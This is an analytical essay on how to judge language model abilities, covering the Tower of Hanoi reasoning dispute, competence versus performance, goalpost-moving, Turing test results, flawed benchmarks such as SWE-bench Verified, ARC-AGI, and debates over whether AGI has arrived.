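Testers also need to measure how well people do, rather than assume they would get everything right. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people make systematic errors of judgement. For instance, people often rate two things happening together as more probable than one of them happening, which can't be true. Psychologists conclude that people use rules of thumb that fail on certain questions, not that people can't reason about probability. If people and models fail an altered question equally often, the question can't show that models lack an ability people have.

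People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a model that states a plausible falsehood as fact. People make this error even though they can do more than associate words, so it is harder to treat a model's similar error as proof that it can only associate words. But the comparison doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reason, and separate evidence is needed to show that models can do more than associate words.

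### Does the test measure the ability in its name?

A researcher may write new questions, treat people and models equally, and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of "reasoning" has low construct validity if it mostly depends on reading small print in a picture.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, often have this problem. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Any of these weaknesses can mean that the score doesn't support the claim. If a paper never defines "reasoning", for example, nobody can tell whether its questions are a fair sample of reasoning tasks.

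Researchers can find out what a test measures by breaking its tasks into steps and helping the model with some of them. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with 12 models that accept images and video. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 steps. At each step that depended on earlier ones, they gave the model correct answers to those earlier steps, wrong answers, or no answers.

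Without help, the models did worst on the steps that Hu and colleagues classed as cognitive, with an accuracy of 41%. When they were given the correct answers to earlier steps, accuracy rose to 72%, so more than half of the errors disappeared. The unaided errors had therefore often come from earlier mistakes, such as misreading a picture, rather than from poor reasoning. On the spatial and temporal steps, about three quarters of the errors remained even with the correct earlier answers, which suggests that the models had difficulty with those steps themselves.

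The step that limits a model's final accuracy isn't always the one it does worst. In one task, giving the model the answer to one earlier step raised its accuracy on the final step from 27% to 65%, although it scored lowest on a different step.

However, ten of the 12 models also did better on the cognitive steps when they received wrong answers to the earlier ones. Even a wrong answer may have shown the model how to break down the problem, so some of the rise to 72% might have come from this hint and not from removing earlier mistakes. Comparing correct answers only with no answers would not have revealed this possibility.

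### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, raised nearly all of these problems. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move n discs, one moves the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and moves the smaller discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. A single disc takes one move, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

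Shojaee and colleagues at Apple chose puzzles like this because they could make them harder without changing the rules and expected less contamination than in well-known mathematics benchmarks. They gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to several models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move. On puzzles of moderate size, the same models did better with extra reasoning than without it, but on larger puzzles accuracy fell to almost zero either way. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight discs.

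The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The paper concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities for planning. Critics took it as proof that language models don't reason.

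#### Were some of the failures artificial?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the best-known reply. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. Its most damaging point concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had set these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures.

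They later dropped these puzzles, but argued that their conclusion still held because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable versions only. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, a version that can be solved for at most three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

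The puzzle with 100 pairs needs little planning if the boat holds four. One pair can take each of the other 99 across in turn and row back for the next, so the 197 crossings repeat the same two steps. The model did much worse on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although their solutions are far shorter. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs.

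Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens on the Tower of Hanoi. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, and the main models were limited to 64,000. The last column of the table shows a model's chance of finishing without an error, assuming an invented accuracy of 99% per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
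| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

No model could have written out the moves for 15 discs within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the list of moves for eight discs takes only about 4% of the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a test with a 30,000-token limit that no answer reached, and concludes that the limit was not the main cause of failure.

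Lawsen accepted that the models failed well before they ran out of tokens, and suggested that they had chosen to stop. One output included the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On Harding and Sharadin's account of ability, an answer like this may not count as an attempt at the full list, in which case an evaluator should discard it instead of scoring it as a failure. But this can't explain most of the failures, because a model that makes an illegal move has attempted the puzzle and got it wrong. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

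Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. However, he ran only a few trials. More importantly, the models could have recalled the program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the same program works for any number of discs. A changed question is supposed to rule out recall, so Lawsen would have needed a puzzle with unfamiliar rules to show that the models could work out a program.

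#### Is a slip the same as a lack of reasoning?

As the last column of the table shows, a model could get each move right 99% of the time and still seem to collapse at about eight discs. Each extra disc doubles the number of chances to make a mistake, so the model's success rate would drop suddenly as discs were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

Shojaee and colleagues object that random sampling of tokens isn't the main cause of the collapse. When they set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most likely token, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of them. This is good evidence that randomness doesn't explain the collapse. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness if the wrong token is sometimes the most likely one.

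The error rate also doesn't seem to be constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12, and a constant rate would give no reason for such a difference. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up as a task gets longer, until one of them is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise, r, and one for how many kinds of wrong answer compete with the right one. When the second number is 2, the formula simplifies to

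accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model like this would do almost perfectly on short tasks and badly on tasks only a few times longer.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit shows that accumulating errors could produce the curve, but other causes might produce it too.

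If slips are the problem, catching them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request to the model covered a single move and left out the history of earlier ones. The system repeated the request until one answer was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, k, and it discarded answers that looked suspicious, for instance because they had the wrong format. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

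p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of making every move correctly, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Voting helps only if the model's most common answer is right. If the model usually chose the wrong move in some position, more votes would make that move more likely to be selected. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could make each individual move, but not that it could organise the task, since the researchers had already divided it into single moves.

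Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also divided the puzzle into shorter requests, each asking for several moves, but they didn't use voting and ran only ten trials at each size. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs. Most of their moves were legal, but they moved the discs back and forth without ever finishing. Slips can't easily explain this, and it looks more like poor planning.

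Both sides were partly right. Some of the original failures were artefacts of the test, but the failures at eight discs were real, and others have reproduced them. Those failures don't necessarily show a lack of reasoning, because writing out 255 moves without a mistake requires sustained accuracy as well as an understanding of the method. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the method made no difference, which suggests that carrying out the moves was an obstacle in itself. The test therefore can't show that the models were unable to find the method. The study also compared models with each other, not with people, and it is unclear how many people could write 255 correct moves without a physical puzzle.

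Newer models can solve harder puzzles than earlier ones could, but they still fail when the puzzles get hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) reports that all the models it tested solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely at the fourth. On a puzzle about measuring water by pouring it between jugs, every model was perfect up to the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the fourth, and none succeeded at the fifth. Stronger models have come out since the study.

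### When is it fair to excuse a failure?

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly, readily suspecting that a model lacks the competence when it succeeds but rarely considering that it might have the competence when it fails. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always means a missing ability "auxiliary oversight".

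An auxiliary factor can be an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested in two ways whether models can distinguish the correct "every child has studied" from the incorrect "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and they measured which sentence the models gave a higher probability. The probabilities often showed more knowledge of grammar than the answers did. Judging a sentence explicitly is an additional skill, and a person can speak correctly without being able to say what is wrong with a sentence.

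A model may also fail a problem because it has too little computation to solve it. Researchers gave an experimental model a sentence with a missing word, about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the missing item was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model preferred "jars". After more rounds, it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. Its weights hadn't changed, so the early failure didn't show that it was unable to solve the problem.

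Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face. The networks developed a general method, but for a while the answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with it.

An extra demand is harder to classify as auxiliary when it is close to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABD. The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet so that a different letter came next. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. People also have to keep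 track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet as they do.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a model's failure comes from the parts of the system that normally produce its successes. If it comes from other parts, the factor that caused it is auxiliary. This definition is reasonable but hard to apply to a large model, because researchers seldom know which parts produce its successes.

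A more practical approach is to remove the suspected factor and see whether the model then succeeds. In the letter puzzles, a tester could give the position of each letter in the shuffled alphabet. If the model then solved the analogies, counting had been the obstacle. If it still failed, trouble with counting could no longer explain the failure. A tester who gave the model a code interpreter would have to be careful, because a program might solve the analogy as well as do the counting. Without a test like this, a defender of models could blame any failure on some auxiliary factor, and no result could count as evidence against the ability.

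The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that when a model succeeds by a method different from ours, the method can't be general. They reject this assumption, as Block does in his Martian example, and instead ask whether the method works on new cases.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for judging models. Someone might object that we have to judge models by it, because it is the only clear example we have of thinking in language. Knowing how people reason does suggest what to look for in a model, but whether a model needs to reason the same way is a further question. Under their position, a model that uses a strange method must still succeed on the altered questions too.

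### Reading too much into fluent text

The opposite error is to credit a model with human abilities because its text resembles that of a person who has them. Millière and Rathkopf think this is perhaps the more irresponsible of the two errors, and that fear of making it explains why researchers are so quick to dismiss models.

In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, Lawsen took a model's sentence about stopping to avoid a long answer as a sign that the model understood the pattern and had decided not to write it all out. But the sentence may only imitate what people write, like a chatbot's claim that it can solve differential equations. Similarly, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggested that models wrote less on the hardest puzzles because they implicitly recognised that they couldn't solve them. But a model could also use fewer tokens because it made an early mistake and ended up with a short,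 wrong answer.

Asking for only a few moves at a time tests Lawsen's reading, because the model then has no long answer to avoid. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight discs. We can't take "I'll stop here" as evidence that a model could have finished, whatever made the model write it.

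## When is it fair to change the standard after a model has met it?

A tester has a good reason to rewrite a riddle that models may have memorised, because a correct answer to the old one is no longer good evidence that a model has read the story. People also raise a standard because a machine has just met it and they don't like what that implies, which is a worse reason. Replacing a standard after a system has met it, without a reason that is independent of the success, is called goalpost-moving. The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases someone says that only a system with a certain ability could do X, a machine does X, and the same person then asks for Y.

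### The AI effect

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once AI researchers have found it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think* and wrote that it leaves the field with the problems it hasn't solved. Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the quip "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that people regard a system as just computation once they understand it.

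The AI effect, in which people stop calling a task AI once machines can do it, is sometimes only a change of label. Reading printed text from a scanned page used to be a central problem in AI and is now an ordinary feature of office software. Hardly anyone calls it AI any more, but nobody denies that the software can read the page. The effect matters for judging ability only when people also withdraw a conclusion about what a system can do or what its success shows.

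Aaronson complains that people did this with chess and then with Go. In 2024 Scott Alexander added more cases in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* on Astral Codex Ten. The table includes several of their cases and some later ones.

| Standard | What people said beforehand | When a machine met it | What people said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating everyone at chess | Hofstadter (1979): a program this good would have general intelligence | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov | It was only brute-force search |
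| Turing's imitation game | Turing (1950): it can replace the question "Can machines think?" | 2025, when interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time | The game measures how humanlike a system seems |
| Winograd schemas | AI scientists in the 2010s: solving them takes true understanding | Around 2020 | The examples may have been in the training data |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Aaronson's imagined sceptic (2024): "wake me up when it wins Gold" | July 2025, with five of six problems solved | The five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve |
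| ARC-AGI-1 | François Chollet (2019): its puzzles test how well a system learns something new | By 2026, with a score of 98% | Its designers had already released harder versions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Its designers (March 2026): people can solve all of it, and the best model scores about 0.5% | September 2026, with 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software | OpenAI says the test is saturated, and its designers say they aren't claiming AGI |

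### Pride, weak tests or unintelligent parts?

Alexander offers three explanations. People may be too proud to credit a machine with intelligence. The tests may have been weak, because intelligence is easier to mimic than anyone expected. Or intelligence may always consist of parts that don't seem intelligent, so that any system we understand looks like mere search, statistics or pattern matching. He endorses all three. He tends to dismiss a single advance as a trick, but a long list of advances tends to make him think people are wrongly moving the goalposts. On reflection, he leans towards the third explanation.

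These explanations call for different responses. If people are being evasive, they should accept the conclusion they said they would accept. If the test was weak, they should drop the conclusion and look for a better test. If intelligence consists of unintelligent parts, finding such parts in a machine is no reason to reject the standard, as we saw with Claude's method of adding. Alexander goes further and suspects that "intelligence" is a meaningless concept. I don't think this follows, because we can measure the length of a traffic jam even though none of the cars in it is a traffic jam.

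Chess is mainly an example of a weak test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess and do nothing else. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997, Deep Blue proved him wrong by beating the world champion. It searched through enormous numbers of moves and couldn't talk about anything. Its lack of other abilities gave people a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, though its use of search alone would not have.

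Aaronson mocks something different when he imagines people responding to Deep Blue by saying that "everyone always realized it would" win. Someone who says this doesn't admit that an earlier standard has failed, and so doesn't have to explain why the next one, Go, should be any better.

### How much should a pass change our minds?

Suppose we are 20% confident that a model has some ability, and we think a system with that ability would pass a certain test 95% of the time. How much a pass should change our minds depends on how often systems without the ability would also pass. With p for our starting confidence, a for the pass rate with the ability and b for the pass rate without it, Bayes' rule gives our confidence after a pass as

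pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose we are 20% confident that a model has an ability before it takes a test, and that systems with the ability pass 95% of the time. If systems without the ability pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise our confidence to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 83%. If a shortcut lets 60% of them pass, our confidence should rise only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48), or 28%.

Someone who says before a test that only a system with real understanding could pass it is claiming that b is very low. If the model then passes, they need to show that there was a shortcut, not just suggest that there might have been one, before they can lower their confidence from 83% to 28%. A suspected shortcut should still count in proportion to how likely it is. If we think there is a one in ten chance that such a shortcut exists, b averages 10.5%, and a pass should leave us 69% confident.

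A critic also can't say that a pass shows nothing if they would have treated a failure as proof that the ability was missing. A pass leaves our confidence unchanged only if systems with and without the ability pass equally often. They then fail equally often too, so a failure would also have shown nothing. One result can still be more informative than the other. With the 60% shortcut, a pass raises our confidence from 20% to 28%, while a failure lowers it to 3%.

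Changing the test for a good reason does little harm to a model that has the ability. Suppose a tester shows that the shortcut exists and writes a new test that blocks it, so b is 5% again. If the model passes this test too, our confidence that it has the ability should rise from 28% to 88%, assuming nothing else links the two results.

### What did GPT-4.5 pass?

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. From the 1990s, an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, tested chatbots against expert judges. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the organisers discontinued the contest in 2020 without ever awarding the grand prize.

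In the same study, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s, had a success rate of 22%, slightly better than GPT-3.5 with its best instructions.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen then ran the game with three parties, as Turing had proposed. Nearly 500 people took part, including undergraduates at the university and paid participants recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes chose which was the person. A replication allowed 15 minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, won 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the people it was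 up against. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and Llama 38%.

Whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on the pass mark. It fooled interrogators 36% of the time, which meets the 30% minimum in Turing's prediction but is well below the 50% expected if interrogators were only guessing.

In 2024, Astral Codex Ten predicted that when language models passed the Turing test, nobody would care, and people would decide the test had been wrong. Ben Bergen's comments on his own result partly support this prediction. He says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than by showing how much they knew.

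The results give an independent reason for his view. Interrogators picked ELIZA about 23% of the time and GPT-4o about 21% of the time. ELIZA fits the user's words into templates, while GPT-4o could write working programs and solve many mathematics problems. A test on which they score about the same can't be measuring the abilities that GPT-4o has and ELIZA lacks. Giving GPT-4.5 the persona also doubled its score without adding to its knowledge of the world.

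GPT-4.5 still showed that it could keep up a conversation with a suspicious stranger who was comparing it with a real person. Bergen distinguishes this from the ability to work out how to seem human, which the models appeared to lack, since they did much worse when nobody told them what character to play.

Results have differed between versions of the test, and they also depend on the judges. UC San Diego undergraduates did slightly better than online participants, possibly because they could ask each other about the campus. Sociologists have long used imitation games in a similar way, to find out whether an outsider can pass as a member of a community. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) points out that in the studies where models passed, the participants were in the United States, the conversations were in English, and the models needed elaborate instructions. It moved the test to Finland,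 which the researchers expected to be particularly demanding, and reports that a model passed there too. This was a fair way to raise the standard, because the study identified what the earlier passes had left open and then tested it.

Turing may also not have meant to set an exam with a pass mark. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that six common criticisms of the test, including that it is a bad benchmark, are unfair to Turing. He traces most of them to an influential reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Aaronson reads the game as a challenge to sceptics to say what kind of conversation convinces them that another person has a mind, and then to imagine having exactly that conversation with a machine. On this reading, Turing was asking people to choose their standard in advance and apply it equally to people and machines.

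### Pronouns and confessions

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The cake didn't fit in the tin because it was too big", "it" refers to the cake, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the tin. Since most of the words stay the same, a system can't get both right just by noticing which noun usually appears in such sentences. The designers hoped that a system would need to know something about cakes and tins.

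Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that several AI scientists said in the 2010s that no machine could solve the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas without true understanding. When a GPT model solved them, some suggested that its training data had contained all the known examples. This suspicion was reasonable but unproven, and anyone could have tested it by writing new sentence pairs. If a model had failed those, memorisation would have been the better explanation for its earlier success. Alexander says that, as far as he knows, nobody now claims that GPT models can't use pronouns correctly.

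Critics who accept this might still deny that the models understand anything. They may have been wrong about how much understanding pronouns require, as Hofstadter was about chess. But Deep Blue's limits were obvious, whereas a language model that handles pronouns can also do many other things. A critic who changes their mind about pronouns therefore needs to say what the model lacks and how anyone could tell, or it seems fair to accuse them of evasion.

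Consciousness is not an ability, but a standard for it provides a clearer example of a fair change. When Alexander studied philosophy in about 2004, many philosophers thought that if a computer said it was conscious, and nobody had deliberately programmed it to, it probably was. Language models later said so constantly, at least until companies trained them not to. But imitation explains these claims, as it explains a chatbot's reports of anxiety. The philosophers hadn't thought of a machine trained on people's descriptions of their own experiences, so they were right to give up the standard once one existed.

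### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Aaronson turned his complaint about moving goalposts into a thesis. He claims that it is only a matter of years before AI built on current methods matches or beats the best human performance in any game or contest with suitably objective rules. The contest must not have been designed specifically to tell people from machines, and enough examples of play must be available to the AI. The thesis covers only objective contests, and he says these may not be all that we care about.

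He calls the thesis falsifiable despite its "weasel phrases", but without a deadline it is hard to see what would falsify it. If no AI has won some contest by 2040, a defender can say that AI needs a few more years. The exception for contests designed to separate people from machines also seems odd in hindsight, because the imitation game is such a contest and a model has won it.

Aaronson's bet was much better. He wagered $100 against his friend Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that DeepMind's system earned 35 of the 42 points, a gold-medal score. On the terms he described, Aaronson won.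 His thesis requires more, because a system that leaves one problem unsolved hasn't matched the best human performance.

Some people immediately played down the result, and at least one had a good reason. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that bad luck with the problems made the contest a poor measure of progress. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. The author had also written before the contest about what it might show.

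Epoch AI isn't denying that the models have the ability, so its remark isn't an example of the AI effect. If we are already 90% confident that a model has an ability, a pass on our 95%-and-5% test raises our confidence only to 99%. The same pass would raise a doubter's confidence from 20% to 83%. So it is reasonable to say "we didn't learn much" only if earlier results had already convinced us.

### When the test is faulty

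SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of whether models can fix real software. It has 500 problems from public programming projects. The model changes the project's code, and a program runs tests to check whether the change works. In February 2026, when leading models were already scoring highly, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

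OpenAI gave two reasons for wanting to retire a widely used coding benchmark, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, has since rated this one "Flawed".

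Memorised problems make a model look better than it is, and faulty tests make it look worse. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A score well above that could be a sign that the model remembered details of the expected solution that the problem never mentions.

It was fair for OpenAI to retire this benchmark because anyone can check a faulty test without trusting the company, and the test would be just as faulty if every model had failed the benchmark. Independent checking matters here because OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmark, so it might have had other reasons to retire it. We now need other evidence to find out how well models fix software, but the audit doesn't show that they can't.

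### Three versions of one test

The ARC-AGI tests are harder to judge, because their designers have replaced them repeatedly. A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers shouldn't help much. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules.

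Chollet, who designed the original test, gave a reason to keep making new versions. He wrote in 2024 that we will know artificial general intelligence has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If that is the standard, a new version of the test doesn't change it, because each version is another attempt to find such tasks. A model meets the standard when those attempts fail. But he stated this rule late, in a post about a model that had just done very well on ARC-AGI-1.

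The rule also limits what a low score can show. The designers look for tasks that people can do and models can't, so the best model's score of only about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release is unsurprising. The score shows that such tasks still existed, but not how common they were. Someone who looked for tasks that models can do and people can't, such as adding eight-digit numbers almost instantly without paper, could make people look just as bad.

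Less than six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model receives during a long game.

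OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Both are reasonable because they answer different questions. Astra's 99.9% score with extra software is the relevant one for judging whether any existing AI system can solve these games. To judge whether Astra is better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in July, we should compare their scores on the standard harness, since using the 99.9% would give Astra an easier test. But anyone who dismisses the 99.9% has to explain what the extra software did that the model should have done for itself.

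### Lowering the standard

Enthusiasts also change standards, usually by lowering them. In 2014, a simple chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test by pretending to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana said its "AI scientist" could write papers good enough for a leading computer science conference. Astral Codex Ten points out that the only judge was another AI, which seems to have accepted just one of about eighty papers.

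A more serious dispute is about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argues that it has. It uses a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In her summary for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test, the second includes Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two, and that hardly any human reaches the third.

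Their best point is that many objections set a standard that people don't meet. Nobody is right about everything or has mastered every field, and people confidently misremember things. If a person can be intelligent without making a revolutionary discovery, we can't require one of a model. Hussain and colleagues likewise call for "consistent goalposts" between people and models.

But Chen and colleagues don't seem to hold their own standard fixed. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that they define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. Their example of Stephen Hawking shows that someone can be intelligent without being able to move, but it doesn't show that a system with no control of a body can do almost all human cognitive tasks, if controlling a body is one of them. They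 could avoid the problem by making only the less exciting but more easily tested claim that models can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do through text.

The same thing happens with goals. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer when asked. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison doesn't address this view.

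Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They go back to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They say people have since weakened the idea of AGI, some by equating it with doing well on benchmarks and others with doing a large share of economically useful work. Legg and Hutter's definition has the advantage that it predates ChatGPT, so it can't have been written to exclude it. But the definition has no pass mark, so it can't settle whether a particular system is intelligent enough to count as AGI.

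Some of their evidence is specific enough to be useful. In one experiment, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This difference matters to anyone who relies on the verdicts, and a later model might not have it. Other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but the size of that gain depends on how many firms use AI and how they use it, as well as on what AI can do. They also say that models struggle with long tasks, without saying how long. METR has measured the length of tasks that models can complete, and it has been growing fast.

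Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that humans and models are not equally mysterious. He says we know that models work by predicting tokens, and that this is enough to explain what they do without intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. This turns the superfluity argument about prediction into a standard. No machine could meet it, because everything a machine does has a mechanism, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent because we get the concept of intelligence from them. That may be why we know the word applies to people, but it doesn't explain why understanding a mechanism should count against anything else.

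The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends a more modest asymmetry on Daily Nous. He thinks that knowing engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should make us slower to infer intelligence from its behaviour than from an unaided person's. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop, which we can normally do at a glance. If we learned that many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough.

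I think Maudlin is right that we have reason to start with less confidence in a model than in a person, and to take more seriously the possibility that it passed a test without having the ability. But someone worried about fake fruit can cut it open or taste it. His argument supports giving models more tests than we give people, and more varied ones, but not ignoring the results. It therefore doesn't justify his claim that no output alone could ever convince him.

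The quarrel is partly about the word "intelligence", which neither side has defined well enough to settle it. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* rejects the Nature comment's view of intelligence and recommends clearly describing what machines do. People who disagree about AGI could agree on many of these descriptions, such as which problems a model solves, how often, and with what help.

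### Setting the standard beforehand

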